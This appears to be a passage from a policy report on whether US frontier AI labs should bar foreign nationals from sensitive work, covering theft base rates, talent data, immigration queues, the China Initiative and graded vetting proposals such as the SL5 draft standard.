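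The labs would then employ four thieves, three of them foreign nationals and one a citizen. A ban on foreign nationals would exclude three thieves and 2,997 innocent people, so 99.9% of those excluded would be innocent. If foreign nationals were ten times as likely to steal, the ban would exclude 30 thieves and 2,970 innocent people, and 99% would still be innocent. Because theft is so rare, a lab could infer almost nothing about any one person from even a large difference between the groups.

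The thief who was a citizen would still be employed, and if the labs filled the 3,000 empty jobs with citizens who stole at the same rate as those already there, they could expect 0.5 more thieves, for a total of 1.5. The true number would probably be higher, because a foreign intelligence service that could no longer get its own nationals hired would try harder to recruit Americans.

Reducing the number of thieves from four to one and a half would be a large improvement, particularly if one stolen set of weights could be a disaster, and the percentage of innocent people excluded doesn't answer that argument for the ban. But the labs need controls against theft by the remaining citizens anyway, and the same controls work against foreign nationals. If those controls stopped nine thefts in ten, there would be an average of 0.4 successful thefts without the ban and 0.15 with it. The ban would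 then prevent a quarter of one theft on average, while still excluding the same 2,997 innocent people.

### Security and counterintelligence hiring

Labs have hired former intelligence and law enforcement officers to deal with insiders of any nationality. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation published six weeks after Alfozan's arrest. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

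Some of this was in place before the Alfozan case became public. OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security in August 2025, a month after Alfozan joined. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council the same year, with David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, among its members. Constantin doesn't give dates for the CIA recruits or the internal-risk hires, so it is unclear how much the labs did in response to the arrest.

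The new staff may also help the labs work with the government. Former intelligence officers are usually citizens who have held clearances, so a lab with a classified contract could more easily get them cleared to read the government's threat reports.

In a securities filing before its November stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that governments and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. A citizenship rule would not reliably stop an impostor, who could pose as an American, and it would not protect a US citizen who could be pressured through parents living abroad. To find impostors and employees under pressure, a lab has to verify who its applicants are and keep paying attention to the people it hires.

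## What excluding non-citizens would cost the labs

Frontier labs don't publish their researchers' citizenship. Anyone estimating how many people a nationality limit would affect has to work from surveys of where AI researchers studied, a few remarks by company staff and some visa records.

### Birthplace, education and citizenship

CSET estimated that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security. A citizenship rule would not exclude all of them, because many foreign-born researchers have naturalized and some foreign-educated ones are American by birth.

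The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan and took her first degree at Princeton, so she is foreign-born but American-educated. An American with an Oxford degree is foreign-educated and could get a clearance. A Chinese citizen who took every degree at MIT would be counted as American in a dataset that classifies researchers by university, but any rule excluding Chinese nationals would still apply to him.

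The best series of figures sorts researchers by where they earned their first degree. The think tank MacroPolo began it as the Global AI Talent Tracker, and Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* continued it in September 2026, after MacroPolo closed. Each edition samples researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 2019 figures below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and one 2022 figure, the 38% in the last row, comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

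| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Of those with Chinese first degrees, share working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Of those working in the United States, share with Chinese first degrees | 27% | 38% | About 42% |

Sheehan and Zhuang give slightly different workplace shares for 2022 (42% in the United States and 28% in China) but show the same trend.

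The 2025 edition's figures also imply that about two-thirds of the researchers working in the United States took their first degree abroad, which is close to CSET's 70%. Researchers with American first degrees were 13% of the sample, and 89% of them stayed in the country. Those who stayed were just under 12% of everyone sampled, while the United States employed 34%.

These figures describe conference authors and may not fit a frontier lab. Researchers report their own career histories on OpenReview, the site NeurIPS uses for submissions (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The study could trace a little over 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. Labs that keep their methods secret publish less, so their staff are probably underrepresented. None of the editions recorded citizenship.

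### What the labs have disclosed

The closest thing to a company figure comes from Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's director of national security partnerships. "Roughly half of our research team aren't U.S. persons," she told a conference, according to ClearanceJobs. The figure probably dates from 2025, since she spoke of 2026 as in the future.

The estimate of how many OpenAI researchers were foreign nationals depends on whether she meant "U.S. persons" in the legal sense, which includes permanent residents. If she did, well over half were foreign nationals, because the half she counted as U.S. persons included some too. If she was using the phrase loosely for citizens, about half were. Someone in her job presumably knows the difference, but she was speaking informally.

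The available figures for Chinese researchers vary widely. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Washington Post article, cites The Economist's finding that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. It also cites a leaked list suggesting that half of the original team at Meta's Superintelligence Lab came from China.

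In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic called talent one of its most important advantages and warned that immigration changes "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). It also told investors that the government might retaliate for its views on AI policy with "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes that the filing gives no figure for the staff who might be affected and describes no actual visa case.

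Rahman also found government records of 219 H-1B approvals for Anthropic between fiscal 2021 and 2026. This count is a poor measure of the size of the company's foreign workforce because it omits permanent residents and people on other visas.

### A team of 100

Suppose a lab has a research team of 100, made up as follows:

- 35 US citizens, 10 of them naturalized
- 15 permanent residents, 5 of them Chinese citizens
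- 50 people on work visas, 10 of them Chinese citizens

The figure of 50 foreign persons comes from Mulligan's remark, read in its legal sense. The figure of 15 Chinese nationals comes from the GPT-5 figure, on the rough assumption that about as many Chinese graduates have since become Americans as there are Chinese citizens who studied only abroad. The number of permanent residents is a guess. The last column shows the result if Mulligan meant that half the team were not citizens. In that case, the team would have 50 citizens, 15 permanent residents and 35 people on visas.

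| Rule | People who lose access | If half the team are citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | 65 | 50 |
| U.S. persons only | 50 | 35 |
| No Chinese nationals | 15 | 15 |
| No Chinese nationals, except permanent residents | 10 | 10 |

The first two rules would remove a third or more of the team on either reading. The effect of a ban on Chinese nationals would vary much more between labs. On a team like Meta's, with 50 people from China, the ban would exclude 40 if four in five had kept their Chinese citizenship.

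The excluded non-citizens would lose access to the restricted work. They could also lose their jobs if the lab had little else for them to do, which may be the case if most of its research goes into one model.

### How long citizenship takes

A lab could in theory wait for its researchers to naturalize, but they would first need a green card and then, in most cases, five years as permanent residents.

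The green card is the slower part for people born in China and India. The law generally limits each country to about 7% of the employment-based green cards issued in a year, based on where applicants were born. A Chinese-born researcher who has become a Canadian citizen still waits in the Chinese queue unless she can use the birthplace of a spouse born elsewhere.

The State Department's monthly Visa Bulletin shows how far each green card queue has moved. EB-1 is the category for outstanding researchers and people of extraordinary ability, and EB-2 is mainly for people with advanced degrees. In October 2025, EB-2 green cards were available to Indians whose cases dated from before April 2013. The table uses that month's dates and adds five years.

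| Researcher and category | Date the queue had reached | Wait for a green card | Wait for citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-born, EB-1 | December 2022 | About 3 years | About 8 years |
| Indian-born, EB-1 | February 2022 | About 3½ years | About 8½ years |
| Chinese-born, EB-2 | April 2021 | About 4½ years | About 9½ years |
| Indian-born, EB-2 | April 2013 | About 12½ years | About 17½ years |

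The queues have moved since then, and applying for citizenship adds some months. More importantly, the dates only show how long the people now at the front have waited. An Indian researcher who joined the EB-2 queue today would be behind everyone who had joined since 2013, and could wait much longer than 12 years.

Under a citizens-only rule, a 30-year-old whose lab files for her green card in her first week would be at least 38 before she could work. Under a U.S.-persons rule, she could work as soon as she had the green card, which takes three or four years for a strong researcher in the EB-1 queue. Several generations of models would be released during either wait.

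The EB-2 route has also become less dependable. Rahman reports that the administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the labor certification program, which most employers must use to sponsor someone in this category. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors more skilled immigration, points out in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) that more than 300,000 green cards authorized by Congress have gone unused. It wants the government to reissue them.

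### The H-1B fee

In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions. One judge upheld the fee, but a federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, and an appeals court refused to revive it in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). By late October the administration had appealed and court orders were still blocking collection.

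In August, the administration also proposed a charge of $103,265 on every H-1B petition that counts toward the annual cap, which is 65,000 visas plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees (DHS, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 2026). TechNet, a trade association whose members include Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the government to withdraw the proposal.

There seems to be no study yet of how the first fee affected hiring at AI labs. The fee would hardly matter to a large lab. If Anthropic had paid $103,265 for each of its 219 approvals, it would have paid about $22.6 million over six years, equal to roughly six hours of its revenue in the first half of 2026. That estimate is probably too high, since such counts normally include renewals. A start-up with ten employees would have far more trouble paying, and some future lab researchers get their first jobs at small companies. IFP cites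 a CSET study in which 66% of the 50 most promising American AI start-ups in 2019 had an immigrant founder.

Uncertainty may hurt the labs more than the fee does. The administration has proposed ending the 60-day grace period that lets foreign workers stay in the country after losing a job. A researcher whose lab let her go because of a nationality limit would then have almost no time to find another employer, so she might well take an offer in London or Toronto before she was let go.

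### The China Initiative

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to prosecute economic espionage. Many of the cases against academics alleged undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions rather than theft, and a number of them failed. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer and naturalized citizen, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

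The program is the best natural experiment available on the harm suspicion causes, because it raised the risks for Chinese-origin scientists in the United States but not for most of their colleagues. Researchers can compare what happened to the two groups.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin faculty at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid of conducting research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. The survey had no comparison group, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer it. A 2021 survey, which Sheehan and Zhuang cite, found that 42% of Chinese university researchers felt the government had racially profiled them.

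Scientists who consider leaving may not leave, so Xie and colleagues also tracked scientists' affiliations through publications. Departures of Chinese-origin scientists from the United States rose by about 75% after 2018, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. But departures were already rising before the China Initiative began, so it can't account for all of them.

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, tried to isolate the effect of political tension with a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a similar, unaffected group from the change in the affected group. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American PhD program, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay in the country. Many went to other English-speaking countries. Anti-Chinese sentiment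 also seems to have reduced the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, also found that output declined among scientists who had worked with people in China, relative to those who had worked with people in other countries. The decline was larger when papers were weighted by their impact. The study covered more than 113,000 scientists around the time the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Those investigations overlapped with the China Initiative but were a separate program.

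For the team of 100, the effect on output looks small next to the direct loss. Suppose 20 of its members are ethnically Chinese, including US citizens. A 2% to 6% fall in their output would be like losing about one person, whereas a ban would take 15 people off the work. But the fear also affects the citizens, and no nationality rule would apply to them.

#### Whether the results carry over to companies

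These findings may not apply to labs because the studies cover universities, where scientists depend on federal grants and can face prosecution over a disclosure form. Lab researchers don't apply for grants, and they earn far more than professors, often partly in shares they would lose by leaving early. That makes them less likely to leave.

Other factors also led people to leave during the same years. Sheehan and Zhuang list visa delays that began in 2018, travel bans during the pandemic, and a drop in flights between the two countries, which in 2025 were still below 30% of their earlier level. China's AI industry had also become a much better place to work. The comparison designs control for some of these factors, but not for those that affected only Chinese scientists.

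The largest difference between the China Initiative and a nationality limit at a lab, however, is that the limit would take away researchers' access to their own research, on the first day and for everyone it covered. The China Initiative frightened people but generally left that access in place. A researcher who put up with suspicion because the work was exciting might not stay once the work was gone, so the departures after 2018 could underestimate how many would leave under a nationality limit.

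### Movement between the United States and China

AI researchers already in the United States mostly stayed between 2019 and 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions and had papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies.

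The ten who left included Yang Zhilin, who earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download. Yang left by choice, and it is unclear whether a friendlier immigration system would have kept him.

Figures for other sciences show more movement. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that in the early 2000s, more than nine in ten Chinese nationals with American science and engineering doctorates were still in the United States five years after graduating. For more recent graduates, the rate had fallen to about 83% by 2023. The center also describes a study that counted 31 scientists in chemistry, physics and the life sciences returning to China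 from abroad in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022.

The same study suggests what China gains from each returnee. Local scientists who began working with a returnee saw their citation-based quality scores rise by about 8% that year and about 15% after three years. The comparison included only people who already had foreign coauthors, to avoid crediting the returnee with the general benefits of international work. The study did not cover AI research, but know-how about training large models, much of it unpublished, probably spreads in a similar way.

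In AI, the bigger change is that fewer people come in the first place. In 2019, 56% of the NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees were at American institutions. The 2025 figures imply that the share had fallen to about a quarter. (Chinese graduates made up about 42% of the 34% working in the United States, or roughly 14% of the sample, and 57% of the whole sample came from China.)

The United States has still gained more researchers than it lost. In the 2025 sample, 30 people educated in China worked in the United States for every American-educated researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. That ratio reflects where people worked in 2025, and many had made their decisions years earlier. Prokerala's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports that experts warn the latest visa limits and research cuts may not show in the data yet.

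An American limit on foreign researchers would come when Chinese graduates have better alternatives than ever. In 2018, a young Chinese researcher who wanted to work on the most advanced models had few places to go outside the United States. Now she could join Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba without leaving China.

### Costs beyond headcount

Even if nobody resigned, a limit would slow down the people who kept their access. On the team of 100, any two researchers can now discuss a problem, which makes 4,950 possible pairs. Under a citizens-only rule, only 35 people could discuss the restricted work, and the number of pairs would fall by 88%, to 595. Research would slow by much less than that, because most pairs on a real team never need to talk. But a stuck researcher often doesn't know in advance which colleague has seen the problem before, and that colleague may be one of the 65 excluded.

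The lab would also have to keep separate restricted and open versions of many things, including its repositories, chat channels, meeting notes and computing cluster permissions. Whenever someone improved a tool on the open side, another person would have to copy the change to the restricted side and test it again. RTX and Boeing pay staff to do this kind of work full time and have still made hundreds of mistakes.

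Supervision would also take staff time. If the lab let its 50 foreign persons continue under escort, and a U.S. person had to spend four hours a week checking each one's work, the other half of the team would spend 200 hours a week on checks, or a tenth of each person's 40-hour week. A lab could spare that time, but the checks might soon become as cursory as those of Microsoft's escorts.

Applying for licences would take less of the team's time but delay its work more. A U.S.-persons rule with licences could require 50 applications. At the 2025 average processing time, the researchers would miss two months of work, and Chinese staff could wait much longer, as Chinese employees of chip makers did in 2018 and 2019.

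#### Fewer safety testers

Some of the first jobs closed to non-citizens would be in safety testing. Even the narrow limits that Just Security proposes would keep certain foreign staff out of weapons-related tests, and a rule restricting access to the model itself would keep them out of all testing.

A lab that loses testers is more likely to miss dangerous flaws in a new model. Suppose ten people examine a model before release, and each has a 20% chance of finding a specific dangerous flaw. If they work independently, all ten will miss it about 11% of the time. If five of them lose access, the remaining five will miss it about 33% of the time. Real testers share ideas and overlook the same things, so the gap would be smaller in practice. It would be larger if the excluded testers had skills the others lacked. For example, someone who grew up speaking Mandarin or Farsi may notice that a model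 refuses a dangerous request in English but grants it in another language.

The lab could make up for this by testing for longer or hiring more citizens as testers, but a company racing its competitors to release a model will be tempted to do neither.

### Whether citizens could fill the posts

Supporters of a limit can fairly say that the labs have never had to manage without foreign researchers, so nobody knows how well they would do. The labs pay some of the highest salaries in the country, and if they could hire only citizens, they would presumably pay even more, train people faster and look beyond the usual universities. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose by about 371% in a year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. This might suggest that a lab can grow without hiring in proportion, but revenue reflects sales more than how many people it takes to invent the next model.

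The argument is strong for a small team, because a lab that needs 20 citizens for a classified contract can find them among its own staff, as defense contractors and intelligence agencies have done for decades.

Hiring only citizens lowers the quality of a lab's hires more as the number of posts grows. Suppose a lab wants to hire 100 of the 300 best AI researchers in the country, and 105 of the 300 are citizens. Without a citizenship requirement, it can hire the top 100. With one, it has to hire 100 of the 105 citizens, including nearly all the weakest, and leave almost none for its competitors. The real pool is larger and less neatly ranked, but the labs would all be competing for the same citizens. One lab could outbid the others, but the labs as a group could only draw people from universities and start-ups, where some would otherwise be teaching the next generation.

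The supply of American researchers can grow, but slowly. An American student drawn by higher pay to start a PhD in 2027 would finish in about 2032. IFP reports that more than half of the people who earned STEM doctorates in the United States from 2015 to 2017 were foreign nationals. Between 2015 and 2019, employment of computer research scientists rose by 73% and their average pay by 27%, four times the national rate, which IFP takes as evidence that supply could not keep up with demand. Those figures predate the current boom. Anthropic told the government in 2023 that there was a domestic shortage of qualified workers, but it was asking for more visas and so had a reason to say this.

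### Whether theft would cost more

The stronger argument for a limit is that a single theft could do more harm than excluding non-citizens would. A foreign government that copied a leading model's weights would get for almost nothing what cost billions of dollars to make, and might use the model to attack American networks.

This can be tested with the earlier invented example of a ban on 3,000 foreign nationals, which is also the source of the numbers of thefts prevented in the table below. If replacing each foreign national cost the labs $500,000 a year in lost research, higher pay and duplicated systems, the ban would cost $15 billion over ten years.

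| | Thefts prevented in ten years | Loss per theft at which the ban pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| No other controls | 2.5 | $6 billion |
| Controls that stop nine thefts in ten | 0.25 | $60 billion |

Neither figure is absurd, since investors were discussing values well above a trillion dollars for Anthropic before its listing, and the damage to national security could be larger than any commercial loss. Someone who expects a stolen model to cause a catastrophe could reasonably accept the ban even in the second row. But models become outdated quickly, so most would be worth much less to a thief after a year, and many insiders take documents or plans worth far less than the weights.

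The table leaves out the knowledge that dismissed researchers could take to foreign competitors, which counts against the ban. No export rule can make them forget what they learned about training models at American labs. If 3,000 people lost their jobs and a tenth of them joined foreign competitors, the ban would have sent 300 experienced researchers abroad. Even without the model weights, they would know which ideas had worked and which expensive experiments had failed, and that knowledge might be useful for longer than any single model.

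Opponents of limits sometimes overstate how certain it is that this would help China much. The Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that more than half had never studied or held a post outside China. DeepSeek built strong models mostly with people whom American immigration policy never affected. A few hundred arrivals from American labs would still help it, mainly because they would know how its competitors work.

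Restricting posts to citizens costs a lab much less when the rule covers fewer people. If only five members of the team of 100 can copy the model's weights, reserving those five posts for citizens would cost the lab very little, since it has 35 citizens to choose from. Even if the lab had to replace the people in all five posts, at $500,000 a post, the rule would cost $2.5 million a year, compared with $32.5 million for a citizens-only rule covering the whole team.

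## Proposals for vetting lab staff by level of access

A lab that reserves the five most sensitive posts on a 100-person team for citizens still has to decide how closely to check those citizens and what to do about the other 95 people. Under graded vetting, the lab works out how much damage someone in each job could do, then checks people in the riskiest jobs most thoroughly, whatever their nationality.

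The federal government grades its own jobs this way. eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* requires the head of each agency to assign every national security position one of three sensitivity levels, based on the damage its holder could do. The type of background investigation depends on the job's grade, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. For jobs that need a clearance, agencies apply these levels in addition to a citizenship rule, while the proposals for AI labs would use them in place of a citizenship rule.

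### Three levels of checks

In a July 2026 article for Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel proposed that labs adopt technology control plans and sort staff by what each person can access.

| What the employee can do | Check before access |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work away from unreleased models | Export status, and a search of the government's restricted-party lists |
| Query unreleased models, or run weapons-related or cyber evaluations | Review of travel, contacts and financial ties involving countries of concern |
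| Move raw model weights, or disable a model's safeguards | Review based on SEAD 4, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

Continuous vetting means routinely checking for new information, such as a sudden large debt, after the first decision. For staff in the top group, a lab would consider much the same factors as a clearance adjudicator, but it could approve a Canadian or a Chinese citizen.

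Khawam and Schnabel expect most employees to need only the first check. That may be true of a whole company, which includes lawyers and sales staff, but it is unlikely for a research team, where most of the job is querying unreleased models. On the team of 100, five people might be in the top group and nearly all the rest in the middle one.

The middle group's review uses the ITAR's test of "substantive contacts", which on a plain reading covers an engineer who phones her parents in Chengdu every week. If a lab treated every such contact as disqualifying, it would exclude most of its Chinese researchers and many naturalized citizens. Khawam and Schnabel want each person's contacts and conduct to decide the outcome, so the lab would have to assess each contact and distinguish a weekly call to a retired parent from an undisclosed salary from a Chinese university.

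They also want labs to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses, since a record of opened files would miss information that a model produces on demand. The log would deter misuse, help the lab find violations and provide evidence for any violation the lab reported to the government. It would also collect the most dangerous responses in one place, so the lab would have to restrict who could read it.

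Staff who pass vetting still need an export licence if their job requires one. Many of those who need one would be Chinese citizens on work visas, who have almost no chance of getting a licence for ITAR data. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore keep them out of certain evaluations designed to draw out weapons information, but let them use the models for other work.

This arrangement would not have helped Anthropic's foreign staff in June. Even a researcher who had passed the most thorough review would have needed a licence, because the order applied regardless of vetting. Khawam and Schnabel ask the government to publish a framework for vetting foreign staff. To protect researchers from another such order, the framework would need legal force, for example as a licence exception for vetted employees.

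### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the labs, has written a more detailed scheme. Security Level 5 is the research organization RAND's term for defenses that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable governments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an operation as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

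The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, and the obligations accumulate:

| Level | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A standard nondisclosure agreement and monitoring |
| 3 | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also giving notice of travel, and two-person approval for critical operations |
| 5, for people with custody of the weights | Also special procedures for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

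Employees at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the questionnaire for clearance applicants. At levels 4 and 5, the lab also interviews the employee and their references. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, so a company with 3,000 employees would carry out at least 2,000 screenings a year. This is much more intrusive than the Just Security plan, which requires the long questionnaire only for the top group.

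The draft's rules for protected areas could be difficult to work under. Only people at level 5 may enter these areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Every workstation on the protected network must be in one of these areas. If the team of 100 had five people at level 5, each would have to escort 19 colleagues. The lab would have to raise many more researchers to level 5 or move much of their work off the network.

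SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later version of the screening rule, concentrates on people who can enter the "weight enclaves" unescorted. These enclaves are the isolated systems that hold the model weights, and far fewer people need to enter them.

Some of the draft's strongest protections do not depend on judging anyone's character. For example, the draft requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave, which would slow a citizen and a foreign national equally. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and the limit were ten gigabytes a day, a thief using that connection would need at least 200 days to copy them all.

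The personnel rules do not require citizenship. The draft's appendix lists "screening equivalency standards for non-US citizens and international offices" as an open question, which means the task force has not decided how a lab should check a researcher whose records are in another country. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs" but say private vetting is inherently limited.

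In the later version, the task force offers labs two ways to vet staff for the highest levels of access. A lab could use the private scheme, or it could form a partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides who gets access. The task force thinks the partnership would give the strongest assurance. But if agencies applied their ordinary clearance rules, including the citizenship requirement, the partnership would be closed to foreign nationals, who are the hardest to vet privately.

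### Government help under NSPM-11

President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, a week before the order against Anthropic. Section 4(c) gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with threat intelligence, joint testing, research and better protection for data centers.

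The agencies could therefore meet the requirement without vetting anyone. The memorandum does not define the vetting help or mention foreign employees. It is unclear whether any lab had received such help by the October 3 deadline. The agencies do not have to announce their partnerships, so some could be operating without public notice.

The government could probably help labs most by searching its own records for information that private investigators can't provide, much as the Energy Department does when it checks foreign scientists. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive details and give the lab only a recommendation about access.

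A lab that took a researcher off a project on an agency's unexplained recommendation could also have difficulty defending the decision in court, because Title VII's national security exception might not cover a voluntary partnership under a presidential memorandum. The researcher would have difficulty challenging the agency's recommendation, since the memorandum creates no rights enforceable against the government.

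Labs may also hesitate to give the government the names of their foreign staff. Anthropic has told investors that the government might retaliate against it through its employees' visas. In his national security AI memorandum, the President told agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In his part of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says the memorandum's central credibility problem is the gap between its wording and people's confidence in how the administration will carry it out. Vetting would require more trust than most forms of cooperation, though he was not writing about it.

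The memorandum also calls for a reserve of outside AI specialists who could help the government when needed. It does not explain how the reserve would work, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Foreign nationals could presumably join for unclassified tasks, but the citizenship rule would keep them out of most classified ones.

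### California's law on background reports

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates background reports. An employer that orders one from an outside investigator must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy.

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, argued to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that employers should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate it concerns, and he wants Congress to override the law on this point (Lyons, 2026, *Written Testimony*). A spy who read the assessment could learn what the investigators knew and perhaps who had told them. Lyons co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps American companies defend themselves against economic espionage.

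Lyons overstates the problem when he says the law prevents companies from making these assessments. A lab can still order a report on someone's debts, degrees and outside companies, as long as it accepts that the person may read it. The law is a more serious obstacle when the important information comes from a confidential source.

His proposal is also broad. He would give companies, particularly in technology, federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, a test the government normally applies to companies. He would also require foreign-influence background checks for every federal contractor and grant recipient. Just Security proposes a much narrower override, limited to certain procedural requirements for defined sensitive AI jobs.

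The privacy objection is that the copy of the report is often a person's only chance to correct a mistake. Many people in China share the same few surnames, and an investigator could easily mistake one Wang Wei for another who owns shares in a military supplier. The applicant would spot the error at once, but the lab might not. A contractor employee who is refused a clearance gets a statement of reasons and can contest the decision. Under Lyons's proposal, an applicant for a private job could be turned down over the same error without learning of it.

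Labs may not need an override if the government does the secret part of the vetting. A lab could buy an ordinary report that the applicant is free to read, and an agency could separately search its classified records. The applicant would still need a way to challenge the agency's advice, perhaps through a reviewer with access to the full file.

Thiergart and colleagues list as another open question whether monitoring staff is feasible under California's privacy law and Illinois's biometrics law, so overriding ICRAA alone would leave part of the problem unsolved.

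### British clearance

Britain already gives security clearances to some non-citizens. Its system relies heavily on how long a person has lived in the country, because officials need a history they can check. The three main levels are:

| Level | Typical use | Residence normally expected |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorist Check | Work close to public figures or at certain sensitive sites | 3 years |
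| Security Check | Regular access to Secret material | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting | Regular access to Top Secret material | 10 years |

Officials conducting a Security Check look at criminal and financial records and search the files of MI5, the domestic security service. Developed Vetting adds a long interview and inquiries with people who know the applicant. The residence test applies to British citizens as well as foreign nationals, so a Canadian who has worked in London for six years can be considered for the Security Check, while a British citizen who has just returned from eight years in Singapore may have more difficulty.

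The residence periods are guidelines, and departments can make exceptions. Applicants still need an employer to sponsor them. Many posts, including jobs at the intelligence agencies, remain closed to foreigners, and some documents are marked for British nationals only. Officials can also refuse applicants over foreign ties, so a Chinese citizen who has lived in Britain for ten years has no guarantee of approval.

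A residence test would help many researchers in the United States. A Chinese-born scientist in the faster green card queue waits about eight years for citizenship after her employer files. Under a five-year residence rule, someone who had just spent five years on an American PhD could be eligible on her first day at a lab.

A lab could adopt such a test for the few people who handle its weights, and count years spent in any country where it can verify records. It would need to show that the job required the test, since the rule would exclude recent immigrants more often than people born in America. The test would reveal little about family abroad, because someone who has lived in California for ten years may still have parents in Shanghai.

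### Citizens only, or citizenship sooner

The OpenAI arrest in October made the disagreement over foreign staff much more public. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, favor hiring citizens. A citizenship rule is easy to audit, and a lab can apply it without judging anyone's private life. But most labs could not lawfully adopt it for all their jobs unless Congress changed the discrimination statute or the government imposed the requirement.

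The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, according to a Reuters report summarized in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

Such a rule would exclude permanent residents as well as visa holders. A Limited Access Authorization would be little help, because it cannot cover communications security information, which the subject probably includes. Constantin notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

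Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI wants to make more researchers eligible for clearances. In April 2026 she called for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers and described them as a national strategic asset, Dwoskin and colleagues reported. Her employer would benefit directly. A small precedent, 8 U.S.C. § 1427(f), lets the government waive most of the residence requirement for citizenship for up to five people a year who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence.

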